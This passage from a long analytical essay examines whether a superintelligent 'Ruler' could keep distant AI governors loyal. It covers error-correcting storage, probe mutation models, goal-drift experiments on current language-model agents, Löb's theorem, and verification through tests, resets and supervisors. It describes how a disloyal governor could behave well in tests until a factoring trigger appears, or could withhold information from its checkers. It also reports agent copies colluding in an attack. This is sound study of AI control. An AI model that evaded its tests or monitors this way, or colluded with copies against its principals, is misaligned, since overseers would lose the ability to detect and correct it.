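The Ruler might combine the two approaches by sending a mind only when a colony needed one. Hein and Baxter imagine an AI that travels between stars as a signal at the speed of light, does its work on a computer at the other end and then returns. Automatic machinery could normally run the colony. When something unexpected happened, it would signal the Ruler, which would transmit a copy of itself. The copy could observe local conditions instead of relying on old reports, and it could leave before it had much time to change. At Proxima, the copy would still arrive eight and a half years after the call. The machinery would also have to keep the receiver safe until then, because whoever controlled the computer could refuse to run the copy or alter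 it first.

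## Whether goals survive copying and learning

A copy of the Ruler that visited a colony for a few weeks would have little time to change, but a resident governor might have millions of years. Random damage could corrupt the stored record of the governor's goals, or the governor could learn things that led it to want something else even if the record stayed perfect. Engineers can make random damage almost harmless with modest resources, but they have no method nearly as good for keeping a mind's goals the same as it learns.

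### Keeping a record intact for a billion years

A computer stores data as bits, each a 1 or a 0, and a cosmic ray or an electrical fault can flip a bit. The simplest protection is to keep an odd number of copies and go by the majority. If three copies of a bit read 1, 1 and 0, the computer treats 1 as correct and rewrites the third copy. It has to repair the copies regularly, or the flipped copies would eventually outnumber the correct ones.

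Lukas Finnveden, who co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, has worked with a rate of 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ errors per bit per day, a figure for ordinary computer memory. At that rate, a store of 10¹⁵ bits (125 terabytes) would suffer about 15,000 flips a day. Now let the Ruler keep five copies, and compare and repair them daily. It loses a bit only if at least three of that bit's five copies flip on the same day. There are ten ways to choose three copies out of five, so the chance of this is about

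10 × (1.5 × 10⁻¹¹)³ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻³²

per bit per day. Multiplying by 10¹⁵ bits and by the 365 billion days in a billion years gives 0.000012. The whole store therefore has roughly one chance in 80,000 of a single uncorrected error in a billion years.

The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of copies. The last column covers colonies in a million billion star systems, the number Forethought had in mind for its guards.

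| Copies | Expected errors per colony in a billion years | Expected errors in all colonies |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 250,000 | 2.5 × 10²⁰ |
| 5 | 0.000012 | 12 billion |
| 7 | 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.65 |
| 9 | 3.5 × 10⁻²⁶ | 3.5 × 10⁻¹¹ |

Each extra pair of copies divides the number of errors by about 20 billion, so nine copies would be enough for every colony the Ruler could establish.

Error-correcting codes can repair errors with far fewer extra bits than whole spare copies require. For example, a million bits can be arranged in a square of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, with a check bit for each row and column that records whether it contains an odd or even number of 1s. If one of the million bits flips, the checks fail for its row and column, which locates the error. This takes 2,000 extra bits, compared with two million for two spare copies. It can repair only one error per square, but better codes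 can repair many. The noisy-channel theorem implies that, under fairly general assumptions, a sender can make the chance of an error in a long message arbitrarily small while lengthening the message by only a constant factor.

Errors can also occur while a computer is processing the data. Repetition again provides the remedy, with several machines carrying out each step and passing on the most common answer. According to *AGI and Lock-in*, the hardware needed per step grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. A calculation of a trillion steps would need about twice as much hardware per step as one of a million.

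A parent probe could also check its offspring before launch. Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, suggests that a simple checksum might be enough to prevent any mutated probe from operating. A checksum is a short number calculated from a large body of data, and a new probe would not start if its software's checksum differed from the original's. A 128-bit checksum would miss random damage in about one in 3 × 10³⁸ cases.

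These figures depend on errors striking each copy independently. That is reasonable for cosmic rays, but a meteor that hits a computer damages all its bits at once, so the Ruler would spread its copies over several sites. If an accident has one chance in a thousand of destroying any given site on any given day, and the colony replaces a lost site within a day, then five sites would have about one chance in 2,700 of all being destroyed on the same day at some point in a billion years. With five copies at each site, the colony would store 25 copies in total. That would be a heavy burden for all of a colony's data, but would take very little storage for the few files that hold its governor's goals.

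Separate sites don't help against a fault that they all share. If every site's repair program had the same bug, and the bug wrote the same wrong value everywhere once in a billion years on average, the chance of corruption over a billion years would be 63 per cent, however many copies there were. Error correction also doesn't stop somebody who has permission to change the record. A governor that wanted a different goal could edit all 25 copies, and they would still match at the daily check.

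### Machines that build worse machines

A machine built from a perfect blueprint can still have faults. Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, argues that faults would build up in the machinery probes use to make more probes, until the probes could no longer reproduce.

Kowald, who works on ageing, takes the idea from cell biology. In a living cell, structures called ribosomes build proteins by following instructions copied from the DNA. Ribosomes are partly made of protein themselves, so they also build parts of new ribosomes, and an inaccurate one may lead to others that are even less accurate. Biologists who modelled this in the 1970s found a threshold of accuracy. Below it, each generation of ribosomes is worse than the last until protein production collapses, which is called an "error catastrophe". Above it, where living cells normally stay, the error rate settles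 at a steady level.

For probes, Kowald offers what he calls a toy model. The first probe's quality is 1, and each replication multiplies quality by 0.95, so after *n* generations it is 0.95ⁿ. The time needed for the *n*th replication, in years, is

*T*(*n*) = 425 / (0.95ⁿ − 0.1).

Kowald assumes that stars are five light years apart and that probes travel at a hundredth of light speed. The first replication takes 500 years, each later one takes longer, and replication stops when the probes' quality falls to 0.1. The probes cover the first 100 light years in 29,000 years and the next 100 in 114,000. Under the formula, the forty-fourth replication alone takes about 91,000 years and the forty-fifth never happens, so the expansion never reaches 225 light years. Probes of constant quality would cover that distance in 45,000 years.

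Kowald writes that this would happen "without a single bit being changed" in the probes' computers. His argument applies to the hardware but not to the blueprint, which is stored in bits that have only two possible values. A slightly weak 1 still reads as a 1, and the computer writes the next copy at full strength. A slightly worn cutting tool, by contrast, makes a part slightly the wrong size, and the error remains unless something measures the part.

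Bad hardware could still damage the blueprint indirectly. If later generations built memory chips that were a hundred times less reliable, the five-copy store would have a million times as many uncorrected errors, because a bit is lost only when three of its five copies flip at once. The expected number of errors in a billion years would rise from 0.000012 to about 12. Adding a few more copies would reduce that number, as long as the colony noticed that its chips were getting worse.

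Whether self-copying machines keep deteriorating depends on how much of its parent's error each one inherits. Suppose a lathe that is off by one micrometre builds another lathe, which builds another, and so on. If each new lathe inherits half of its parent's error and adds a micrometre of its own, the errors run 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, and never exceed 2. If it inherits the whole error, they run 1, 2, 3 and keep growing. A probe can limit its errors by measuring its tools against something its parent didn't make, such as the wavelength of light from a particular kind of atom, which is the same around every star. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, likewise thinks precise measurement and calibration could keep manufacturing accurate over the generations.

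Kowald agrees that such a probe is possible but doubts that anybody would want one, because extra accuracy means more quality checks and more rejected parts, so each replication takes longer. He guesses that intelligent aliens live a few thousand years at most, so they would prefer fast results from nearby stars to reliable results in 40,000 years. At best, his argument explains why mortal builders would make probes that eventually fail. A Ruler that expected to last for billions of years and cared about distant colonies would accept slower replication to get the accuracy.

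Even if Kowald were right about every builder, his probes would fail by breaking down. A colony that could no longer build ships would fail to do what the Ruler wanted, but it wouldn't threaten anyone.

Ellery would also limit how many generations a line of probes can produce, just as the "Hayflick limit" caps how many times a human cell can divide. How much this would restrict the Ruler depends on how it expands. If the probes spread in hops of five light years, a limit of 50 generations would end the expansion at 250 light years, hardly farther than Kowald's failing probes get. If the Ruler instead launched probes straight from home to every reachable galaxy, as in Armstrong and Sandberg's scenario, a limit of two or three generations might barely reduce its reach.

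### Probes that prey on other probes

Sagan and Newman feared that mutated probes would overrun the galaxy, but in 2005 Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand proposed that mutants might instead hold back the expansion by dismantling other probes for their materials. A probe already contains refined metal and working electronics, so taking one apart could be easier than mining an asteroid.

Wiley replies that the predators would have trouble catching their prey. The original probes move outwards from home at top speed, and a predator that appears behind them must stop at each star to copy itself, just as they do. One that appears east of home can't reach the western frontier before the originals get to the far edge of the galaxy. It can, however, cut the originals off from the stars on its own side, a region Wiley calls a predator "shadow". If predators arose independently in enough places around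 home, their shadows could join up and confine the originals. Wiley thinks mutations would be far too rare for this.

Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, simulated both populations on a network of 500 stars. He used the Lotka–Volterra equations, with which biologists describe foxes and rabbits. For a single star with *R* prey and *P* predators, they have the form

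d*R*/d*t* = *bR*(1 − *R*/*K*) − *aRP*

d*P*/d*t* = *cRP* − *mP*.

Prey multiply at the rate *b* until they approach *K*, the most the star can support, and predators eat them at a rate set by *a*. Predators multiply only by eating, at a rate set by *c*, and die at the rate *m*. In many of Forgan's runs the two populations rose and fell with a period of about nine million years, and in the simplest runs they settled at steady numbers. Large numbers of prey survived, so he concluded that predation couldn't explain why we see no alien probes.

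The same result would be worse for the Ruler. Predators stop growing in number when *cR* = *m*, so they hold the prey to *R* = *m*/*c*, however many the star could otherwise support. With the values in Forgan's single-star test, they would hold the prey to 1,000 at a star that could support 20,000. The Ruler would have lost 95 per cent of its workforce, although the remaining probes would be plenty for an astronomer to find.

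Forgan's predators starve when they run out of prey. Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, think this is unrealistic, since a mutated probe would probably still be able to mine asteroids. In their model, where the mutants can also live on raw materials, the originals die out even if the mutation occurs only once. The mutants multiply faster than they break down even without prey, so their numbers keep growing until they eat the originals faster than the originals can copy themselves. The mutants then spread about as fast as the originals would have, so the expansion continues with mutants in place of the originals.

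That model leaves out travel between stars, so it doesn't address Wiley's point that the frontier might stay ahead. It also gives the originals no way to defend themselves. But it shows that a single successful mutation could matter a great deal, whereas in Forgan's version predator and prey numbers rise and fall without either dying out, as Ellery expects. None of these models estimates how often a dangerous mutation would occur. If copying is as reliable as the five-copy sum suggests, random damage might never produce one.

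Chen and colleagues advise designers against making a probe stop gathering resources once it has mutated too far to recognise the other probes as its own kind, though this seems sensible. They argue that linking the two functions makes it more likely that a single mutation will disrupt both and produce a predator that eats only the original probes, which would slow the growth of the whole population. Their advice is sound for a designer who wants as many probes as possible, of any kind. But the Ruler cares what kind of probes it has, and might gladly accept slower growth if mutants usually shut themselves down.

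Mutation could also undo an order to stop. Wiley discusses a 1998 model by Geoffrey Landis in which each new colony has a one-in-three chance of founding others and otherwise stays put for good. The colonies that stay put eventually form a closed shell around the rest, and the expansion ends. Wiley changed the model so that colonies occasionally changed their minds. However rarely they did so, some colony on the shell eventually started launching ships again, and given enough time the expansion reached every star. A Ruler that relied on its outermost colonies to stay put would need their goals to be as stable as if it wanted them to keep expanding.

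### When a correct memory isn't enough

Error correction only ensures that a computer processes its data correctly, so it can't stop a governor's goals from changing as the governor learns about its star, its neighbours and its own machinery.

Whether the governor's goals stay the same as it learns depends largely on how its mind stores them. If they are stored in a separate file that learning never changes, the Ruler only has to protect the file. Human values seem instead to be spread across many habits, hunches and patterns of thought, any of which experience can alter. Nobody knows whether a mind able to run a star system could keep its goals in a separate file.

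Even goals stored in a separate file depend on concepts from the rest of the mind. Suppose a governor with orders to produce as much bent metal as possible learns that hydrogen conducts electricity like a metal under the pressures inside giant planets. If this hydrogen counts as metal, the governor already has a planet full of it and might do best to stir it. Otherwise, it should mine iron. The words "bent metal" are still in its file, and every copy is identical, but they no longer determine what the governor should do. *AGI and Lock-in* connects this problem with what the researcher Peter de Blanc named "ontological crises" in 2011.

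Majority voting protects only against mistakes that voters make independently. If each of five governors had an independent 1 per cent chance of accepting a bad argument about metal, a majority would accept it only about once in 100,000 times. But if the argument exploited a weakness in their common design, all five would accept it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest using voters with somewhat different backgrounds. This should help with errors that come from experience, but not with errors that come from the design.

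The Ruler could forbid its governors to think about questions that might change their goals. *AGI and Lock-in* mentions a ban on philosophy as an extreme example, and suggests that a cautious institution could accept a safe but imperfect answer to any dilemma it considered too risky to think through. The metal governor, for example, might leave the hydrogen alone. That would lose little if hydrogen doesn't count, but would waste most of the planet if it does. The Ruler would also find it hard to know in advance which subjects to ban, since the trouble with the metal began in physics rather than philosophy.

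However, there are good reasons to expect a governor's goals to drift less than a person's. Human goals change with hunger, age, social pressure and new arguments, probably because such changes helped our ancestors to survive and reproduce. The Ruler would have no reason to build most of them into a governor. A governor that wanted bent metal would also have a reason to keep that goal, since a future self with other interests would bend less metal. But it could resist only the changes it recognised, and if it decided that hydrogen is a metal, it might think it had understood its old goal better, not changed it.

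Perhaps it would have come to understand the goal better. The Ruler might have reached the same conclusion about hydrogen at home, and the drift that matters to the Ruler is change it didn't want. The Ruler also keeps learning. If it changes its mind after a ship leaves, a governor that has preserved its goals perfectly for a million years will still be pursuing what the Ruler wanted when the ship left.

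Small risks add up over the years, as they do over generations of probes. A governor with a one-in-a-million chance of drifting each year would probably have drifted within a million years. Resets and supervision could catch some of the changes, but the record of the governor's goals would look perfect even after it had drifted.

### Why identical copies can disagree

Even without drift, two copies can come into conflict if their goals contain the word "I" or "me". Salib's metal-bending AI, for example, would compete with its own copies for metal.

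People want many such things for themselves. *AGI and Lock-in* therefore describes a problem with staffing an institution with brain emulations, programs that reproduce the workings of a particular human brain. Copies of the same person could fight because each would want its own happiness. An institution might be able to make the emulations more devoted to a common goal, or keep them in line through strong controls. Shulman examined this kind of cooperation in a 2010 paper on "superorganisms", groups of copies whose members would sacrifice themselves for the group, and Hanson responded in 2011.

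The Ruler might have the same problem with copies of itself. If it wants to go on existing, and not just to have theorems proved, a copy will want its own survival and might not care about the original's. The Ruler could edit the copy so that "me" meant the original, but the edited copy would be a new design, without the long record of behaviour that made an exact copy easy to trust.

Copies whose goals don't refer to themselves can still disagree, because they see different evidence. Suppose two governors both want theorems proved, and both start with a 50 per cent estimate that a nearby star is hostile. One detects signals that are four times as likely if the star is hostile as if it is peaceful, and raises its estimate to 80 per cent. The other detects equally strong evidence that the star is peaceful, and lowers its estimate to 20 per cent. The first now wants to use their shared fuel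 for defence, while the second wants to use it for computing.

If they pooled their evidence, the two sets of signals would cancel out and both governors would return to 50 per cent. Copies can do this more easily than most people can, since they reason in the same way and started with the same beliefs. But if they are ten light years apart, each has to wait ten years for the other's evidence, and they may have to decide about the fuel before then. Each must also trust the other's report.

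Local interests can arise in a similar way. A governor that has spent 100,000 years building a computer knows exactly what it could do with more fuel, but knows its neighbour's plans only from old reports. Each may honestly conclude that its own project deserves the fuel more. They could use the colonies' shared dispute procedure to settle who gets it, but the loser might be left with a half-finished computer.

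Copies that cooperate with one another aren't necessarily loyal to their principal. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that copies of OpenAI's agents had cooperated outside their instructions in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

### Goal drift in today's AI agents

Researchers have begun to measure whether AI agents built on language models stick to the goals they receive. In *Technical Report* (2025), Arike, Donoway and colleagues made four models manage the portfolio of an imaginary investment firm. The opening instructions gave each agent a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the firm's investments. The agent then received news stories and emails that pushed it towards the competing goal of making money, though none of them ordered it to switch. In other runs, the two goals were swapped.

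The researchers compared each agent's investments with those it made without any pressure. If it put 80 per cent of its budget into suitable stocks when left alone and 60 per cent under pressure, its drift score was 0.2. When the instructions merely stated that the goal was profit, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. When they merely stated that it was low emissions, scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37. Telling the agents firmly to pursue that goal and ignore everything else reduced drift a great deal. Every model drifted to some extent, but the best, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. (A token is a word or part of a word, so this is about the length of a novel.)

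In another test, the agents had to pursue one goal as a means to another and then switch to the second. The longer they spent on the temporary goal, the more they tended to stick with it afterwards. Shulman's Eudaimonian probes would face a much longer version of this test, since they would race for billions of years before building their intended societies. Arike and colleagues found signs that the agents were increasingly copying the pattern of their own earlier actions. A probe that kept its instructions separate from the record of its journey might avoid that particular problem.

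Newer models did much better on the original test. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, found practically no drift over 30 rounds of trading in any model they tested except the older GPT-4o mini. They then let GPT-4o mini drift for 30 rounds and had each of the newer models take over its portfolio and its record of past decisions. Several adopted the drift, and some others seemed to recognise the right goal but didn't pursue it effectively. Across the various takeover tests, only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently.

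After one of these switches, the models typically invested new money correctly but didn't sell the unsuitable stocks they already held. In another test, the researchers changed an agent's instructions halfway through, so that it had to continue from its own record of pursuing the opposite goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal, but the version of Claude that reasoned at length before acting usually switched to the new one.

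Drift also depends on the model's existing values. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) reports tests of agents that wrote software while under instructions to obey a rule. The agents were more likely to drift from rules that conflicted with their values, and pressure and a long record of earlier work also contributed.

These experiments are weak evidence about a superintelligence. The goals were a few lines of text competing with a long and often misleading record, and the experiments did not alter the models themselves. A governor's deepest goals would presumably be part of its design. The tests also lasted dozens of rounds, not millions of years, and the improvement between the 2024 and 2025 models suggests that better engineering can remove the simplest kind of drift. The takeover experiment is still a useful warning for anyone who plans to replace a governor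 that has gone wrong, because a fresh successor will need to know what has happened in the colony, and most of what it can read will be the old governor's own account.

### Traits that travel in training data

A governor that trained a successor might also pass on traits by accident. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes an effect that Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. Researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any answer containing anything but numbers and train a second model, the student, on the rest. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes says cats, although its training data never mentioned them.

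Nief and colleagues think the effect is fragile. It appeared in their experiments with LoRA, a training method that saves computing by adjusting a small add-on and leaving the original model unchanged. The effect was weak if the add-on was too small or too large, and it vanished when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the context. In one experiment with wolves instead of cats, the untrained student mentioned wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers. After training, it did so in 50.4 per cent if the researchers began with the standard instructions they had used in training, but in only 12.9 per cent without them.

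Tang and Anand (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that traits could pass between models that differed in size, architecture, starting values and original training data. Swapping the teacher and student often made the effect much stronger or weaker. The effect was more consistent when the student wrote the numbers itself and learned from the probabilities the teacher assigned to them. The two papers used different models and methods, so they don't necessarily contradict each other, but it is still unclear how common the effect is.

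A preference for wolves is very different from a plan to take over a star system, and a superintelligence might understand its training methods well enough to prevent traits from leaking through the training data. If it didn't, it couldn't find the leaks just by reading the data, which would consist of ordinary numbers. Exact copying avoids this risk, but a governor that relied on it would have to give up having a better successor, and might encounter others who had built one.

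## Whether a superintelligence could verify its subordinates

Even if the Ruler can store a governor's goals without error, it still needs a reason to believe they are the right goals and that the governor will keep acting on them. Verification means checking this, before the ship leaves or later in the colony. The most ambitious method is mathematical proof. A proof that a governor would never act against the Ruler would greatly reduce the need for guards or reports.

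### A successor that reasons like its maker

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which do the same in turn, so the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. In the basic case, an agent acts only when it has proved that the action will serve its goal.

Suppose the Ruler works this way, and all its proofs use one fixed set of axioms and logical rules, called S. It wants to switch on a governor that has the same goal, uses the same S and also acts only on proof. Although the two are so alike, switching on the governor is still an action, so the Ruler must first prove that whatever the governor does will be safe.

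The Ruler knows from the governor's design that the governor will take an action only if S proves that the action is safe. To conclude that the action is safe, the Ruler also needs the principle that whatever S proves is true, which S can't prove. The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that S can prove "if S proves P, then P" only when it can already prove P.

Suppose that S proves □P → P, where □P means "S proves P". Any system that includes basic arithmetic can express a self-referring sentence L that amounts to "if S proves this sentence, then P". In symbols, L is equivalent to □L → P.

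1. If S proves L, then S also proves □L, because checking a proof is a mechanical calculation.
2. From L and □L together, S can derive P. So if S proves L, it proves P. This reasoning uses only steps available in S, so S proves □L → □P.
3. By assumption S proves □P → P, so it also proves □L → P.
4. But □L → P is equivalent to L, so S has now proved L.
5. S therefore proves □L as well, and with step 3 this gives P.

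P could be any sentence, so a Ruler that accepted the principle for every P could prove both that blowing up its own home was safe and that it wasn't.

The Ruler can still trust a proof that it has read. *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes a machine whose assistant reports having proved something. The machine knows that the assistant uses the formal system S correctly, but it has to fetch the proof and check every line before accepting the result, even though it knows the proof will pass. A governor 100 light years away would have to send home a proof for each decision and wait 200 years for approval.

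### Ways round Löb's theorem

The Ruler could use a stronger system than its governor. If it adds to S the rule that whatever S proves is true, it can trust a governor that uses plain S. That governor, however, can trust only successors that use a weaker system. A Ruler that started ten levels up could have ten generations of trusted successors, but a colony might go through far more than that in a million years. Each generation would also be able to prove less than the one before.

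Weaver reports that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to build an endless sequence of agents in which each can justify switching on the next and none falls below a chosen level of mathematical strength. Both give the agents some odd beliefs. In one version, the agents can end up believing that standard set theory contains a contradiction, which almost no mathematician believes. In the other, an agent trusts its successor only if an unknown number *k* is above zero, and each handover lowers *k* by one. Someone outside the system can see that *k* may be arbitrarily large, but the agents can't prove that it is positive, and it isn't clear what *k* would mean to them.

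Weaver replaces truth with "assertibility". A sentence is assertible if there is a perfect rational justification for it. In his system, an agent can prove that everything the system proves is assertible, and he lets it act on "P is assertible" as readily as on P. To avoid contradictions, he has to give up two familiar rules. The agent can't always infer P from "P is assertible", and it can't assume that every statement about assertibility is either true or false. As long as the original axioms are true, the system never proves a false statement of arithmetic, or that such a statement is assertible.

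This works well for an assistant that only proves theorems. A governor that acts is harder to approve, because the Ruler has to endorse all its future judgements in advance. One of Weaver's suggestions is to forbid the second agent to act, but then it couldn't run the colony's power stations. His other solution uses repeated assertibility, as in "it is assertible that it is assertible that the goal will be achieved". The Ruler requires some number of repetitions before it acts, its governor requires one fewer, and each later subordinate requires one fewer than the agent above it. The starting number has no definite value, though Weaver suggests imagining it as very large. He admits that the system is nonstandard and doubts that the problem, as posed, has a standard solution.

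A Ruler that didn't insist on certainty would have more options. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) builds on this with mathematical sketches. It defines an agent as trusting a later version of itself if the agent wouldn't choose to modify that version when it had the chance.

In their simplest result, an agent that plans everything it will ever do in a single calculation has no reason to modify itself later, provided its rewards depend on what it does and not on how it thinks. But its later versions only carry out the plan, so it doesn't have to trust them with any decisions. The Ruler, by contrast, needs a governor because it can't plan every decision in advance.

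Demski and colleagues also have a result for an agent that makes one decision at a time without knowing what it will choose later. This is closer to what the Ruler needs, but the assumptions are severe. Each modification may change only one later decision and may not trigger further modifications. The agent must also know how good its later choice will be before it knows what the choice is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing the value of your next chess move before you have found it.

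They also have to assume that the agent will coordinate with itself. Suppose somebody offers it a red button and a green one, erases its memory of the choice, and offers them again. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing for a mixture. If it expects to press red the other time, it will press red this time too. Colonies of identical copies could get stuck in the same way, each doing what it expects the others to do, although they would all prefer something else.

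Learning from experience can't fully replace these assumptions. As Demski and colleagues point out, an agent can never observe all the consequences of a permanent change to itself, because there are always more to come. After a billion years of good reports from a new kind of governor, the Ruler would still have to guess about the next billion.

Löb's theorem is a poor reason for the Ruler not to expand, though. An agent that reasons in S also can't prove in general that its own future proofs will be right. If this stopped the Ruler from sending out a governor, it should also stop the Ruler from relying on its own future reasoning. The more serious gap is that all these results assume agents with known goals, so they don't give the Ruler a way to find out what a trained mind wants.

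Löb's theorem can also help subordinates cooperate. Suppose two governors can read each other's programs, and each cooperates if it can prove that the other will. Let P be "both governors cooperate". If there were a proof of P, each governor would find it and cooperate, so □P → P is true. The governors can prove this from the programs, and by Löb's theorem they can then prove P, so they cooperate. Mathematicians have extended this result to programs with limited memory and time, and the two programs don't have to be identical. *God Hates Singletons* therefore dismisses cooperation by proof too quickly. But each governor has to know that the program it reads is the one the other is running, and a colony ten light years away could send a false copy.

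### Programs that nobody can check

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca et al., 2021) uses a limit closely related to Rice's theorem to argue that nobody could build a general test for dangerous programs. The argument concerns harm to humans, but it applies equally to harm to the Ruler.

No checker can correctly tell, for every program, whether it would ever betray the Ruler. Such a checker would have to judge a governor that searches for an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and betrays the Ruler if and only if it finds one. To do that, it would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have been trying to prove since 1742. The search could be replaced with any other program, with the governor betraying the Ruler if and only if that program stops. The checker could then work out whether any program eventually stops, which Alan Turing proved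 in 1936 that no program can do.

Like Rice's theorem, this result rules out only a checker that must judge every program. The Ruler chooses its own designs, so it doesn't need one. It could use a checker that answers either "loyal" or "can't tell" and discard every design that gets "can't tell". It might have to discard some loyal governors, possibly including the most capable ones.

It would be harder to specify what the checker should prove. "Stops" has a precise definition, but to prove "never betrays the Ruler", the Ruler would need a mathematical description of its own goal, the governor's hardware and the star system. The proof would be only as reliable as that description. A governor that provably never sent a warship home might still send a message that persuaded somebody there to rebel. If the governor could write new programs, it would have to check those too, and would run into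 Löb's theorem again.

### Trusting a governor with everything

Without a proof, the Ruler has to decide how much disloyalty or bad judgement it can accept. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a choice under uncertainty, in which a principal weighs how closely a subordinate shares its values against how accurate the subordinate's beliefs are and what options the subordinate has.

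Suppose first that the Ruler and its governor want the same things but have different information. When should the Ruler be willing to let the governor make any decision whatever? A theorem from earlier work by Dorst and colleagues answers that it must totally trust the governor's estimates. For every quantity *X* and every number *t*,

E[*X* | the governor expects *X* to be at least *t*] ≥ *t*,

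where E is the Ruler's own expectation. If the Ruler learns that the governor expects the fuel to last at least 50 years, for example, it must come to expect at least 50 years too. This has to hold for fuel, enemy ships and everything else that could affect a decision.

Herrmann and colleagues show that the requirement becomes close to perfect alignment if the governor may also have different values. The Ruler should be willing to delegate every decision only if, after learning exactly what the governor believes and wants, it would agree with the governor about which of any two actions is better. Suppose they would disagree about one pair, with the Ruler preferring to mine iron and the governor preferring to stir hydrogen. Somebody could then construct a decision between only those two actions, where the choice matters only if the governor has exactly these beliefs and wants. The Ruler would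 lose by delegating that decision, so it shouldn't delegate every decision.

Delegating a limited set of decisions requires much less. In one example, a principal thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of rain. She will face a bet that costs her *x* if it stays dry and pays 1 − *x* if it rains. Her adviser will put the chance of rain at either 60 or 40 per cent. She thinks he is far too cautious, and that it will certainly rain if he says 60 per cent and certainly stay dry if he says 40. If *x* is 0.9, he would turn down the bet even when he says 60 per cent, but she would want to take it. Even so, whatever *x* is, she does at least as well by letting him decide as by deciding without his information, and she does better when *x* is around 0.5.

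Better information doesn't always make up for different values. In another of their examples, Alice can open a box that is equally likely to contain −5, 3 or 8. She always opens it and earns 2 on average. Bob can first rule out one of the two amounts that aren't in the box. If he wanted exactly what Alice wants, he would earn her about 2.33. But he is equally likely to value an open box 4 more or 3 less than she does, so he earns her only about 1.92, which is less than she gets by deciding for herself.

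A subordinate's greater reach can change whether delegation is worthwhile. Herrmann and colleagues also consider a case in which Bob has the same values and information as Alice but can open two good boxes that she can't. She earns about 0.67 per box and he earns 1.9, so even if he kept 1 from every box, Alice would be better off delegating. The Ruler is in a similar position with a distant colony, because it can't make the colony's urgent decisions itself. The governor only has to do better than an empty star system, not better than the Ruler would on the spot. But greater reach also gives the governor more ways to do harm, such as attacking others, which an empty star system can't do.

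A distant governor has to handle everything that happens, so the Ruler can't keep the dangerous decisions for itself as a careful principal would. The Ruler can still accept a governor whose choices it would dislike in some conceivable situations, as long as it expects to gain over the situations that the colony will meet. But a long-lived colony will meet a great many situations. If the two would seriously disagree about one important decision in a billion, and the colony makes a thousand important decisions a year, they would disagree about once in a million years, or about a thousand times in a billion years. A hostile neighbour that knew about the disagreement could cause it deliberately by offering the governor exactly that choice.

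The theorems are less restrictive for Forethought's guards because the guards have far fewer kinds of decision to make. The Ruler could tolerate more disagreement with them about matters outside those decisions.

### Tests before launch

*AGI and Lock-in* recommends that tests in simulated colonies concentrate on high-stakes situations, such as a crisis in which the governor plays a pivotal role. Testers at least as clever as the governor could design tests in which it can't tell whether it is in a simulation, and they should be able to recognise a harmful action.

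This uncertainty could itself restrain a disloyal governor. If the Ruler simulated a million arrivals for every real one, a governor waking up at a new star would have only about one chance in a million of being in the real colony, so it might behave even if it wanted to rebel. The protection would weaken over time, because a convincing simulation of a whole star system takes more computation the longer it runs. After 100,000 years of detailed history, the governor could reasonably conclude that nobody would have simulated all of it.

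Tests also can't show that failures are rare enough. If a design passes a million independent tests without a failure, the Ruler can be about 95 per cent confident that it fails fewer than three times in a million. Across the million billion star systems Forethought has in mind, three failures in a million would mean three billion disloyal governors. To show by this method alone that the failure rate was below one in a hundred million billion, the Ruler would need 300 million billion tests without a failure. The tests would also have to closely resemble conditions in the real colonies.

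Some situations may be impossible to simulate. The factors of a very large number can be extremely hard to find, but anyone can check them by multiplying. A disloyal governor could therefore behave well until it saw the factors of one particular number, and testers who couldn't find them could never trigger the rebellion. A million years of real experience might be a similar trigger.

Inspecting the governor's internal computation could help verify its loyalty. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests looking for signs that the system is trying to work out whether it is being tested, since a loyal one would have little reason to. Inspectors might also be able to edit its beliefs so that it was sure a test scenario was real, then observe what it did. They could divide a large mind into small pieces and have many AI systems study one piece each. These methods depend on how readable the mind is. The paper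 rates it as more likely than not, though with a lot of uncertainty, that an institution willing to sacrifice a lot for readable designs could eventually get them.

### Resets and supervision in the colony

After launch, the colony would have to check its own AI systems. *AGI and Lock-in* starts from the idea that a system is easiest to trust when it has learned and done little since its last thorough test. A colony could therefore often reset its AI systems to a tested state. The systems would then have less time to change, and testers would only have to consider short stretches of experience.

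Resets suit routine work, such as maintaining solar collectors, but a governor that lost its memory every week could hardly run a star system. For jobs that need long experience, the paper proposes supervisors that have changed less than the systems they watch. For example, an engineer might spend years on a new reactor, while a copy that had spent much less time on the subject would have to approve each new design. The supervisor might not know whether every choice was the best one, but it could stop anything that looked catastrophic.

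The stored mind that a governor might consult about hard cases could also do the checking. A colony could start a fresh copy for each important check, which would partly solve the problem of who checks the checker. But a disloyal governor could withhold information from the copy or, if it controlled the hardware, never start it.

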